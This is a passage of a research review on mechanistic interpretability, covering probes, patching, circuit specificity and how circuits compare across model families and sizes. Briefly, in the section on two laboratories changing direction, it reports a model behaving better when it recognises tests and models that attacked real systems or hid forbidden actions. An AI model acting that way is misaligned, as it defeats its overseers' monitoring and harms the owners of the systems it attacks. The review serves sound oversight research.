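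The brackets mean rounding down, and "mod *B*" means taking the remainder after division by *B*. For example, 255 in base 16 is 15 × 16 + 15, so the digits at positions 0 and 1 are both 15. The formula suggests an algorithm that computes the power, divides, rounds down and takes the remainder. Three networks trained from different random starting points averaged 99.83% accuracy on combinations of number and base that were not in their training data.

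Darade and Thorat first trained linear probes, which are simple maps from a vector to a quantity of interest. The probes found every step of the formula, in a sensible order. At the token for *D*, they recovered the power perfectly at layer 0 and explained 96% of the variance in the quotient at layer 2. At the output, they explained 94% of the variance in the answer at layer 9. The inputs *N*, *B* and *D* alone explained at most half of the variance in any of these quantities, so the probes detected more than simple correlations with the prompt.

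However, probes also recovered much of the power and the quotient from untrained networks. Training made the power much easier to recover, but closed at most about a third of the remaining gap for the quotient.

Darade and Thorat then tested what the output positions actually receive from the token for *D*. They replaced the keys and values that the output positions read from this token with those from another prompt:

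- If the other prompt differed only in *N* or only in *B*, the networks gave the original answer every time.
- If it differed only in *D*, they gave the other prompt's answer 99.84% of the time.

The quotient depends on all three numbers, so if the output positions were reading it from this token, changing *N* or *B* should have affected the answer too. They therefore get only the position of the digit from this token, even though a probe can read the quotient there. Blocking attention supports the same conclusion. When the output positions could not attend to the *D* token in layers 4 to 9, accuracy stayed at 99.75%, but blocking layers 1 to 9 reduced it to 35%. The output positions get the information they need from the token before the point where the quotient is easiest to read.

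A search for a small set of attention connections suggested a different computation than the probes did, in which *N*, *B* and *D* travel to the output by mostly separate routes and come together there. Circuits with about a fifth of the candidate connections kept 93.4% accuracy, and 17 of the 18 links between positions appeared in all three networks. This overlap suggests that circuits are not always as arbitrary as the results on logical functions might imply, although the same search method found all three circuits.

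These networks are small and trained on one arithmetic task, and the patching experiment tests only one route, so a network might still compute something like the quotient at the output positions. Similar tests in large language models have sometimes changed the output and sometimes not. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed Claude Sonnet 4.5's answer about legs, but when "Spanish" was swapped for "French", the model kept writing in Spanish. A probe or lens can therefore suggest where to intervene, but an intervention is needed to show whether the model uses the information found there.

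### Are circuits specific to a task?

A circuit that passes removal tests might still explain little about how a model does a particular task. Li and Subramani propose that a circuit should also be consistent, meaning that most of its units recur across prompts for the same task, and specific, meaning that removing it harms that task more than others.

The experiments covered five models from three families: Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version, and Qwen3 4B. The six tasks were addition, evaluating logical expressions, identifying indirect objects, answering questions about colours, and answering easy and hard science questions. Each prompt's circuit was the 10% of units that scored highest under EAP-IG or RelP, and each task's circuit was the set of units that appeared in at least half of its prompts' circuits. Reuse is the share of units in a prompt's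 circuit that also belong to the task's circuit. For example, if 62 of a prompt's 70 units are in the task's circuit, its reuse is 89%.

To measure specificity, Li and Subramani set the task's circuit to zero and recorded the loss in accuracy. They then did the same with the circuits for the other five tasks. The specificity gap is the loss from zeroing the task's own circuit minus the average loss from zeroing the others.

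| | Attention heads and MLPs | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median reuse, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Median reuse, RelP | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap, EAP-IG | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Specificity gap, RelP | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |
| Overlap between EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task | 0.23 | 0.16 |

Circuits of whole components are consistent across prompts but hardly specific to their task. Removing the circuit for addition harms performance on the science questions about as much as removing the circuit for the science questions does. Circuits of neurons are specific to their task, but few neurons recur from one prompt to the next. On Gemma 2 2B, circuits of learned SAE features were about as specific as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent.

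The overlap in the last row is the number of units two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either. Two circuits of 20 units each with an overlap of 0.23 share seven or eight units. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, so the choice of method made more difference than the choice of task. Li and Subramani also compared the damage from removing a circuit with the damage from removing a random set of the same size and mix of components. For component circuits, the difference averaged 56% of the model's accuracy with EAP-IG but only 11% with RelP. The RelP circuits therefore mattered much less to the answers, so the low overlap between methods doesn't clearly show that one behaviour can have two equally good circuits.

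Much of the lack of specificity comes from MLPs. In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components appear in the EAP-IG circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them are MLPs. The other three are attention heads. One attends mainly to the start of the text, and the other two attend to whichever tokens matter for the task. In Gemma 2 2B, the highest-scoring 10% is about 23 of 234 units, and EAP-IG circuits consist almost entirely of MLPs. Since the model has just 26 MLPs, circuits for any two tasks have to share most of them.

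When Li and Subramani removed only the components that belonged to one task's circuit and not to another's, accuracy on other tasks usually fell at least as much as accuracy on the task itself. Addition was a partial exception, because its accuracy fell by 95%, compared with 25% on the other tasks. Indirect objects were an exception among the neuron circuits, because removing the neurons did not change accuracy. This is probably because that task depends mostly on attention heads, and these circuits contain only MLP neurons.

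The low reuse of neurons partly reflects how large these circuits are. The models have between about 229,000 and 350,000 neurons, so the top 10% is at least 22,900, while Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 for subject-verb agreement. Many neurons near the 10% cutoff probably have very small effects and could easily drop out on the next prompt. Li and Subramani also tried keeping only 1%, and neurons still recurred much less often than components, but even the 1% set is more than ten times the size of the agreement circuit. Different prompts may also use different mechanisms, as Franco and colleagues found for the two name orders in GPT-2.

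Li and Subramani suggest that sharing components between tasks may help a model handle new tasks, because the shared components could be general-purpose. That would make them worth studying in their own right. Even so, an overlap between two tasks' component circuits is weak evidence that the model solves both in the same way. The study covers models up to 4 billion parameters and tasks with short answers, so larger models and longer reasoning may behave differently.

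### Two laboratories change direction

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) announced that a Google DeepMind team had stopped trying to explain completely how networks compute. The team was disappointed with the progress of such work, including its own. The obstacles it lists include self-repair, which it says keeps interventions from giving clean information, and the approximation error of learned features, which shows no sign of disappearing. Most existing techniques also struggle with large models that reason at length and act over many steps.

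The team now judges methods by "proxy tasks", measurable tasks that stand in for a practical goal. Its main example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had fallen to 0%, partly because it had become better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction for this awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. The direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better, although far more effort had gone into them.

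Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 on SAEs, measuring progress by how well they rebuilt activations. The team now thinks this score was hard to interpret because nobody knew how much error was acceptable. It learned more from practical tests. For example, it had expected classifiers built on SAE features to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. It still considers SAEs useful for discovering things nobody was looking for.

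A proxy task can also test understanding. In one experiment the team cites, researchers had to find a model's hidden goal. A trace can be tested similarly by using it to predict which small change to a prompt will alter the answer. Researchers used the indirect-object circuit this way to predict that repeating the correct name would cause errors. The team warns that people can optimise for a proxy task until it no longer measures what they care about.

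In the discussion of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one commenter objected to the change, arguing that the most important discoveries come from curiosity and that hardly anyone can predict their uses. Another replied that most progress comes from small steps. Google DeepMind's team wants full explanations to be judged by what they achieve on practical tasks, but doesn't ask others to give up on them.

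Anthropic has moved in a similar direction. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December), Lindsey (2026) explains that the team used to aim mainly to break models down into interpretable components and describe how they interact. Over the past year, it has concentrated on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It wants to detect misaligned intentions that a model doesn't put into words and find the causes of unwanted behaviour, while continuing basic research on how models think and generalise.

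One of Lindsey's reasons is that written reasoning may become a less reliable guide to what models are doing. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another is that Anthropic increasingly has to investigate real incidents, including some in which its models attacked real computer systems or tried to hide forbidden actions. Investigators often need to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted, which requires evidence that a concept found in its activations influenced the action.

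## Do different model families compute the same thing in the same way?

A trace that passes every test describes only one model. In Qwen2.5-3B, heads 5 and 7 in layer 24 perform much of the computation that determines whether one number is larger than another. We can't tell whether Llama works the same way by looking at its heads 5 and 7 in layer 24, because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary. The heads work in parallel and the model adds up their outputs, so swapping two heads along with all their parameters would not change the model's output. The numbering of neurons in an MLP is arbitrary for the same reason. Two models also often differ in their number of layers and the size of their residual stream.

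### Four ways to match parts between models

Researchers can match attention heads across models by role. They define a role by what a head attends to or by what happens when they remove it, and then look for heads in each model that fit. A match is evidence that both models have a head with that role, but it doesn't show that they use it for the same task.

Comparing models by relative depth pairs up their layers, not their attention heads, so it supports claims about the stage at which a model does something but not about how the model does it.

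A third option is to compare effects across a set of tasks. In each model, researchers find a circuit for each task and test how well it does the other tasks. They then compare the models' tables of scores, without having to pair parts of one model with parts of the other. Similar tables mean that the models group the tasks in the same way, although the mechanism behind each group could still differ.

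Researchers can also compare two models' representations by fitting a linear map from one model's vectors to the other's using some words, then testing it on other words. If the map accurately predicts the second model's vectors for the new words, the two models arrange information about the words similarly. This test doesn't show how either model computes or uses that information.

Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, makes a similar comparison without fitting a map. For each model, one makes a table of the inner products between the vectors of every pair of words. Rotating all the vectors leaves these inner products unchanged, and the tables have the same size even if the models' vectors don't. With *K* and *L* as the two tables,

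$$\text{CKA}(K, L) = \frac{S(K, L)}{\sqrt{S(K, K)\; S(L, L)}}$$

where *S* measures how closely the entries of two tables vary together after centring. CKA is 1 if the tables differ only by a constant factor and close to 0 if they are unrelated. It is stricter than a fitted map, which can also stretch some directions more than others.

### Induction heads

The classic example of a shared mechanism is the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. If a text mentions "Marie Curie" and later contains "Marie" again, the induction head copies "Curie" as the prediction for what comes next.

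1. A head in an early layer writes information about the previous token at each position, so the vector at "Curie" records that "Marie" came before it.
2. At the second "Marie", the induction head looks for positions with that record. It attends to "Curie" and raises the logit of "Curie".

Elhage and colleagues described these heads in two-layer models in 2021. In 2022, Olsson and colleagues linked the formation of these heads to when models become able to learn from their prompts, as Xu (2026) recounts in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*.

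Xu found induction heads in three models with about a billion active parameters each: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and the mixture-of-experts model OLMoE 1B-7B. The models don't depend on them equally, though. When Xu replaced the heads' outputs with averages, accuracy at identifying indirect objects fell by only 1 to 3 percentage points in each model. But on prompts that ask which of two cities a person lives in, it fell by 14 points in Pythia and 18 in OLMo. In OLMoE it fell by about 6, no more than when Xu removed random heads. So we can't tell what a given model uses induction heads for just from finding them there.

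### Concepts have a similar geometry

The strongest evidence of similarity concerns representations. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) compared 23 base models from six families: Qwen2.5, Llama, Mistral, Gemma 2, DeepSeek and Pythia. One comparison used about 300 words in template sentences such as "Thinking of the conceptual category of [word]". Another used 40 concepts, each in 100 Wikipedia passages.

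For most pairs of models, CKA at the same relative depth stayed above 0.7 throughout the network, with a modest drop near the end. The most similar layers of two models were also at similar relative depths. Agreement was much lower when the researchers scrambled the contexts or compared the models with older word vectors that record only which words occur together, so the models share more than simple word statistics.

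Hu and colleagues also studied how context moves a concept's vector. They took about 1,000 words and recorded each word's displacement φ, the difference between its vector in a particular context and in a neutral one. They then used the pattern of displacements in model A to predict the displacement of a held-out word *w* in model B:

$$\hat{\varphi}_B(w) = \frac{\sum_j s_A(w, w_j)\; \varphi_B(w_j)}{\sum_j |s_A(w, w_j)|}$$

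Here $s_A$ is the cosine similarity between two words' displacements in model A. For example, if "lemon" and "salt" have similar displacements in Qwen, the formula predicts that they will in Llama too. Predictions from Qwen2.5-7B for Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B were consistently better than predictions with shuffled weights.

This is good evidence that different model families learn similar relations between concepts, and that context changes those relations in similar ways. Two models could still use different computations to produce the same relations.

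### Do models group tasks in the same way?

Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) compared the computation more directly in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, using ten tasks in five models. Some tasks involve arithmetic, written in numerals or words, and others involve grammar or word meaning. For each task, they scored edges with EAP-IG on 500 pairs of prompts and kept the top 2.5% as the circuit. They then ran each task with every other task's circuit and divided the score by that of the task's own circuit.

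In Qwen3-8B, for example, the circuit for arithmetic in numerals had a faithfulness of 0.53 on arithmetic in words, while the circuit for arithmetic in words scored 0.57. The relative score is 0.93, so the two circuits are nearly interchangeable on that task. The numeral circuit scored about zero on subject-verb agreement.

Each circuit's ten relative scores form a profile, and a clustering algorithm arranges each model's profiles in a tree. Kisako and colleagues compared two models by correlating the heights at which the 45 pairs of tasks join in the two trees.

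| Models compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-2B with each other | 0.95 to 0.98 |
| Qwen3-1.7B with those three | 0.70 to 0.76 |
| Llama-3.1-8B with any of the other four | 0.45 to 0.59 |

Model family doesn't explain this pattern, since Qwen3-4B agrees more closely with Gemma than with the smaller Qwen. Kisako and colleagues found no simple relationship with size either.

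Llama's circuits for the two forms of arithmetic are nearly interchangeable and transfer poorly to grammar, as in the other models. But its grammar circuits overlap more in function than theirs. The circuit for choosing "he" or "she" has a relative score of 0.59 on subject-verb agreement in Llama, compared with 0.19 in Qwen3-8B.

Part of the disagreement may come from differences in how well the models do the tasks. Llama solved only 11% of the word problems, one of the ten tasks, while the other models solved 23 to 37%. Qwen3-1.7B got fewer than half of the agreement prompts right. If a model mostly fails a task, the circuit found for that task may not describe a consistent mechanism.

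Dividing by the score of a weak circuit also adds noise. In Gemma, the circuit for finding the first step of a calculation had a faithfulness of only 0.24 on its own task. The circuit for judging that a rose is a flower scored 0.26 on the calculation task, which gives it a relative score of 1.08. This probably reflects the weakness of the first circuit rather than a link between the two tasks.

*Beyond Patching* (2026) uses a different method and also finds similar groups of tasks in two small models, GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. The one difference is that recalling an attribute of a person's profession is grouped with two tasks about gender in GPT-2 but is separate from them in Pythia.

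### Comparing two numbers

The heads at the start of this section come from *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* by Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026). They gave six models prompts such as "Is 1923 > 1987? Answer:", which each model answered correctly at least 98% of the time. They then swapped the two numbers to make the second prompt for patching. The table lists the head with the largest effect in each model, and the last two columns show the share of the logit difference that patching restored.

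| Model | Strongest head | Relative depth | Its effect | Next head's effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | layer 17, head 1 | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | layer 24, head 5 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-4B | layer 22, head 5 | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | layer 18, head 15 | 0.64 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | layer 15, head 4 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | layer 25, head 8 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

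Patching at the first digit of either number changed the output in all six models. Bhardia and colleagues conclude that the Qwen models then rely on one or two heads, while Llama and Gemma use many. The table supports this for Gemma but not for Llama, whose strongest head stands out from its second strongest more than in any Qwen model.

Their other evidence is that the vectors for prompts with the answers "Yes" and "No" already form separate groups before the strongest head in Llama and Gemma, but not in Qwen. They looked for the groups in plots of the two directions along which the vectors vary most, so the answer could have been present in Qwen along another direction.

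The models also tokenize the numbers differently. The patched positions imply that Llama splits a four-digit number into two tokens, while Qwen and Gemma use one token per digit. Llama's first token therefore contains several digits, which might let it complete the comparison earlier. This can't be the full explanation, since Gemma also separates the answers early, even with single-digit tokens.

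### Different heads for the same task

Xu's main experiment tested four tasks on the same three models, using only words that are single tokens in all of them. For each task, Xu selected groups of heads by where they attend, replaced their outputs with averages, and compared the change in accuracy with the effect of removing random heads from the same layers. The table shows the group that stood out in Xu's results for each task, with the change in percentage points.

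| Task | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | Previous token: −82 | Repeated name: −32 | Correct name: −18 |
| A later year | Starting year: −69 | Starting year: −1 | Previous token: −6 |
| Next item in a sequence | Current item: −38 | Current item: −81 | Previous token: −58 |
| Which city someone lives in | Correct city, after filtering: −16 | Previous token: −32 | Previous token: −38 |

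Xu concludes that no two of the twelve cells have the same main group with a comparable effect. That seems too strong, because heads that attend to the previous token are the main group for both OLMo and OLMoE in the last row, with similar effects. The −81 for OLMo is also weak evidence about those particular heads, because they are all in the first layer, where removing random heads caused an average drop of 58 points.

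Even so, the differences on indirect objects are large. Removing the previous-token heads nearly destroyed Pythia's performance but slightly improved OLMo's.

Heads with the expected attention pattern can even lower a model's accuracy. In Pythia, removing the five heads that attended most to the right city raised accuracy from 49% to 86%. Four of them attend mainly to the first token of the text but still attended to the city enough to be selected. After Xu filtered out such heads, removing the next five lowered accuracy by 16 points. The same filter failed on OLMo, where it discarded heads that the model needed. Attention patterns are therefore a poor basis for matching heads unless an intervention confirms what the heads do.

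In one of Xu's controls, GPT-2 small preferred the correct name on only 57% of the indirect-object prompts, whereas Wang and colleagues found 99.3% in the same model. The prompts differ somewhat, but not in any way that obviously explains such a large gap, so the exact numbers need to be replicated.

### Recalling facts

Meng and colleagues traced factual recall in GPT-2 XL to MLPs at the last token of the subject. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated this kind of experiment on 17 models and presented four in detail: GPT-2 XL, Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen2.5 1.5B and a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model. For each model, they used 100 facts that it had recalled correctly.

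In GPT-2 and Llama, restoring a single output after adding noise to the subject helped most when the output came from an early MLP. In Qwen and the DeepSeek model, restoring early attention had a notably large effect. These two aren't independent cases, because the DeepSeek model is a version of Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs.

A second experiment didn't confirm the difference. The researchers restored the whole vector but kept either the early MLPs or the early attention noisy. Keeping the MLPs noisy removed much of the benefit in GPT-2 and Llama, but keeping attention noisy had almost no effect in Qwen.

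Choe and colleagues concluded that this test doesn't suppress attention well enough. They then set the updates from attention or MLPs to zero over five layers at a time and counted how many of the model's 50 top tokens were related to the subject. By this measure, early attention mattered more than MLPs in Qwen.

The first two results needn't conflict. If Qwen can get the information through either early attention or another route, restoring early attention helps and disrupting it does little harm, as with two interchangeable heads. So the experiments suggest that early attention can supply the information, but not that Qwen stores facts there. The cause is also uncertain. Choe and colleagues point to architecture, but Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 have very similar designs and different training data.

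### Code concepts at different depths

Wilam (2026), in *What, Where, and How*, compared two models for writing code, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-V1-6.7B, on 58 concepts in the programming language Python and 57 in Rust. For each concept, such as a "for" loop, Wilam wrote prompts that contain it in varied settings and recorded which MLP units were active in all of them. Other prompts contained the keyword outside its role, for example in a comment. If *A* is the set of units active for the concept and *B* the set active for the bare keyword, the score is the share of *A* that is not in *B*:

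$$\text{concept share} = \frac{|A \setminus B|}{|A|}$$

If 200 units are active for loops and 150 of them are also active for the word "for" in a comment, the concept share is 0.25.

Largely the same concepts had a high share in both models, with rank correlations of 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust. But the share peaked about 61% to 68% of the way through Qwen (layers 17 to 19 of 28) and about 19% to 22% of the way through DeepSeek (layers 6 and 7 of 32).

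Much of this gap may come from how it was measured. Wilam applies the same threshold in every layer of both models, counting a unit as active if its absolute value exceeds 0.5, although the typical size of activations can differ between layers and models. For six Python keywords that Wilam describes in detail, DeepSeek has almost no active units until layers 10 to 12, so their share at the supposed peak is a ratio of very small numbers. But in Qwen's late layers, nearly all units pass the threshold.

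A simple classifier also distinguished concepts from bare keywords with at least 97.6% accuracy at every layer of Qwen, so the information is available long before the peak. Switching off the concept-specific units between layers 18 and 21 of Qwen clearly had the predicted effect for four of the seven Python concepts that Wilam lists, but DeepSeek was not tested this way. The evidence that the models favour similar concepts is therefore stronger than the evidence that they process them at different depths.

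### Does the disagreement disappear at a coarser level?

Different model families share some of their computation. The six models that compare numbers all use the position of the first digit, even though their strongest heads differ. Xu's results on indirect objects also look more alike across models when we consider all the heads that matter instead of only those that matter most. Removing the heads that attend to the repeated name lowered accuracy by about a third in Pythia and OLMo. It didn't lower accuracy in OLMoE, but it cut the logit difference between the two names from 3.95 to 0.95. So these heads help distinguish the names in all three models.

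Other differences remain even when models are compared at the same level of description. Kisako and colleagues used the same tasks, method and circuit size for every model, and the tasks still grouped differently in Llama. Hu and colleagues also studied Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, so model families can have broadly similar concept geometry but quite different task groupings. Pythia and OLMo still differ under a coarser description when the previous-token heads are missing. In Kervadec and colleagues' s-Trace study, the amount of computation an input needs was also only moderately consistent between models.

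### How much could the tracing method produce?

Different methods can select different parts even within one model. Seth and colleagues tested six methods on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, where Wang and colleagues had already identified the important heads. EAP-IG's 15 highest-scoring components included 60% of the 15 heads used as the reference. CD-T's included none, because it selected mostly MLPs. CD-T's circuit still recovered 89% of the behaviour in a patching test, and all of it when the researchers set everything outside the circuit to zero. Someone who traced GPT-2 with one method and Llama with the other could easily mistake a difference between methods for a difference between families. EAP-IG and RelP also gave very different results in the comparison of task circuits.

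Using the same method on every model doesn't fully solve the problem, because models have different numbers of attention heads and MLPs. Li and Subramani kept the highest-scoring 10% of components in each model. In Gemma 2 2B, a circuit of that size is small enough to consist almost entirely of MLPs, as the EAP-IG circuits did. Qwen3 4B has 1,188 components, only 36 of them MLPs, so a 10% circuit has about 119 components and at least about 70% of them must be attention heads. The 10% rule alone could therefore produce much of the apparent difference between Gemma's reliance on MLPs and Qwen's reliance on attention.

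Circuits also have to differ more between models than they do between prompts within one model to show that the models compute a task differently. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) used EAP-IG to find separate circuits for variants of the same task. A circuit found on one variant was faithful on another in fewer than half of the pairs tested. Circuits from two studies may therefore differ only because the studies used slightly different prompts.

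*Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits for modular arithmetic are 52 to 82% similar in structure across GPT-2, Pythia and Llama. These percentages mean little unless we know how similar unrelated circuits would be.

Seth and colleagues' study of GPT-2, Pythia, Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Phi models shows how high that baseline can be. Using EAP-IG, they found that circuits from different samples of the same data overlapped by 0.80 to 0.92, on the same measure that Li and Subramani use. But the circuits are very large, with 371 of 528 components (70%) in Llama 3.2 1B. Two random sets of that size would overlap by about 0.54.

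Every circuit in Seth and colleagues' study recovered at least 91% of the behaviour in the patching test. When the researchers set everything outside the circuit to zero, the scores ranged from 0.24 to 1.00. Gemma scored 0.24 on indirect objects but 0.86 on choosing a later year, so the low score isn't a fixed property of the family. The researchers didn't compare the circuits between models, so their results show that one method runs on all six families, but not that the families share a mechanism.

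The most useful missing comparison is between copies of one model trained from different random starting points. Kisako and colleagues, Xu, Wilam, and Bhardia and colleagues all compare single released versions of each model. If two such copies of Llama had a correlation of only 0.6 on the task groupings, we could infer very little about families from Llama's correlation of 0.45 to 0.59 with Qwen and Gemma. If the copies had a correlation of 0.95, the difference between families would be much harder to dismiss.

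## How do traces change with model size?

Models in one family differ mainly in size, so comparing them avoids most of the problems of comparing Llama with Qwen. A difference between the traces of a small and a large model could still mean either that the larger model computes its answers differently or that the tracing method works better on one of them.

### Multiple-choice questions in a 70-billion-parameter model

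Early circuit studies mostly used models about the size of GPT-2 small. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tried the same methods on Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters and 80 layers of 64 attention heads each. They picked a task that smaller models can't do. On MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions from many subjects, Chinchilla gave the correct letter 68% of the time. Versions with 1 and 7 billion parameters scored 25% and 26%, which is no better than guessing.

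The researchers used direct logit attribution to measure how much each component raised the logit of the correct letter relative to the average logit for A, B, C and D. Only 45 of the 5,200 components (32 heads and 13 MLPs) supplied 80% of the total positive contribution. When the researchers inserted these components' outputs from one question into a run on another, the model mostly gave the first question's answer.

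They also found part of the route by which the model picks a letter:

1. "Content gatherer" heads, the most important of them in layer 24, attend from the last token to the text of the correct option and copy information about it to the last token.
2. "Correct letter" heads, the strongest of them in layer 40, use that information to attend to the matching letter and raise its logit.

The letter B comes before the text of option B, so the vector at that letter can't contain anything about the text. The "correct letter" heads seem to find the right letter partly by its place in the list. On ordinary questions, the researchers could reduce these heads' queries and keys to three dimensions without losing performance. With random letters in place of A to D, the reduced version recovered only a third to a half of the performance, so the heads respond to more than a letter's place in the list.

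Lieberum and colleagues didn't cover how Chinchilla computes which option is correct, and they didn't look inside the MLPs. They also had no satisfying explanation for why the two components with the largest direct contributions had much smaller effects in patching. They applied the methods to a large model without much difficulty, but explained only the last steps of one task.

### The largest models traced by late 2026

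Running a very large model is no longer the main obstacle to tracing it. PatchLens offers patching and the logit lens on Llama 3.1 405B, and an R-lens exists for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* includes some analyses of a closed model, Claude Opus 4.6, whose size Anthropic hasn't disclosed.

Attribution graphs lag behind other tracing methods in model size because they need trained dictionaries. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) built graphs for Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters, and described the work in April as the largest study of feature circuits in open models. Graphs of somewhat larger models are possible, since transcoders for Gemma 3 27B are public. All of Hanna and Ameisen's experiments take about a day on one Nvidia H200 chip once the transcoders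 are trained.

Some methods work better on larger models, which makes some comparisons across model sizes hard to interpret. The J-lens did worse than the logit lens on GPT-2 small but better on Claude models, and the R-lens's lead over the J-lens grew with model size. Gurnee and colleagues told Claude models of three sizes to think about a concept while copying an unrelated sentence, and the concept tended to reach the top of the J-lens readout more often in the larger models. Larger models may be better at following the instruction, or the J-lens may work better on them.

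### Do the same components appear at every size?

The Pythia models suit this question well because their developers trained every size on the same data and released 154 checkpoints of each. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) used EAP-IG to find circuits for four tasks in the models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters: identifying indirect objects, choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, completing a date range with a later year, and making a verb agree with its subject.

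They followed four kinds of attention head through training: induction heads, name movers, successor heads and copy suppression heads. Successor heads raise the logit of the next item in a sequence, such as "Friday" after "Thursday", and copy suppression heads lower the logits of words that have already appeared.

These roles emerged at similar points in training whatever the model's size. Most models had induction heads soon after 2 billion tokens and name movers between 2 and 8 billion, out of 300 billion. But the heads that filled the roles changed during training. In Pythia-160M, one head became a name mover after 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one at 30 billion, but the model could still do the task because other heads took over.

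For indirect objects, Tigges and colleagues also checked whether the computation kept the same steps. They ablated the heads for one step and divided the effect by that of ablating all heads that could have influenced the same target. This ratio was generally above 50% in all models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and above 70% for the heads that determine the final answer. One small difference was that Pythia-160M, unlike the larger models, doesn't use the heads that detect a repeated name directly.

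This is good evidence that size alone doesn't have to change how a model does a simple task. But all the models except the smallest ended up about equally good at these tasks, so there was little improvement for a new mechanism to explain. Tigges and colleagues think that harder tasks, which allow more solutions, may show a different pattern.

### Why circuit sizes mislead

Tigges and colleagues defined a circuit as the smallest set of edges that kept at least 80% of the model's performance. Larger models tended to have circuits with more components. The correlation between model size and the average number of components was 0.9 for predicting later years, 0.72 for identifying indirect objects and for verb agreement, and 0.6 for choosing pronouns.

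That sounds as if larger models do the same task in a more complicated way, but they also have more components to choose from.

| Pythia model | Attention heads | MLPs | Total components |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 48 | 6 | 54 |
| 160M | 144 | 12 | 156 |
| 410M | 384 | 24 | 408 |
| 1B | 128 | 16 | 144 |
| 1.4B | 384 | 24 | 408 |
| 2.8B | 1,024 | 32 | 1,056 |

Across these six models, the total number of components correlates at 0.90 with the number of parameters, and circuit size would too if every circuit contained exactly 10% of its model's components. The reported correlations are no higher than that, and with only six models, a correlation of 0.6 or 0.72 could easily be chance. The 1B model has fewer components than the 160M model because its heads and MLPs are much larger. A circuit of 20 components would be a similar share of both models but contain far more parameters in the 1B model.

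Using shares of edges instead of counts doesn't fully solve the problem. Kisako and colleagues found that a circuit for writing out a formula in words, with 2.5% of Qwen3-8B's edges, also did fairly well at arithmetic. It did worse at arithmetic when they kept only enough edges to reach a faithfulness of 0.85 on the writing-out task. The 2.5% circuit probably included edges unrelated to that task.

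In inneratom-ai's tests, larger models in a family needed more neurons but a smaller share of their total. Because counts and shares can move in opposite directions, it is safest to report both at the same level of faithfulness.

### Do deeper models take more steps?

Larger models usually have more layers, which could let them build longer chains of intermediate results. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, looked for such chains, mainly in Llama 3.1 70B. They skipped one layer at a time and measured how much this changed what each later layer added to the residual stream. If layer $l$ normally adds $\Delta_l$ and adds $\tilde\Delta_l$ after the skip, the change is

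$$\frac{\lVert \Delta_l - \tilde\Delta_l \rVert}{\lVert \Delta_l \rVert}$$

Skipping a layer in the first half of the model changed later layers considerably. Skipping one in the second half changed later layers much less, although it affected the current prediction about as strongly as skipping one in the first half. It also had almost no effect on predictions for later tokens, except for a few layers at the end. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half mostly refines the next-token probabilities instead of producing results for other layers to use.

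Harder problems didn't shift the computation to later layers either. The average layer number, weighted by each layer's effect on later computation, didn't rise with the difficulty of maths problems or the number of steps in factual questions, though the researchers tested only 20 examples per level.

Csordás and colleagues compared two model sizes by training a linear map from every layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has 28 layers, to every layer of Qwen2.5-14B, which has 48. The maps worked best between layers at the same relative depth, so layer 14 of the small model corresponds roughly to layer 24 of the large one. The researchers infer from this that the larger model spreads the same kind of computation over more layers. Bhardia and colleagues' results on comparing numbers also fit the pattern of matching relative depth, since the most important head was at the same relative depth in Qwen3-1.7B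 and Qwen3-4B.

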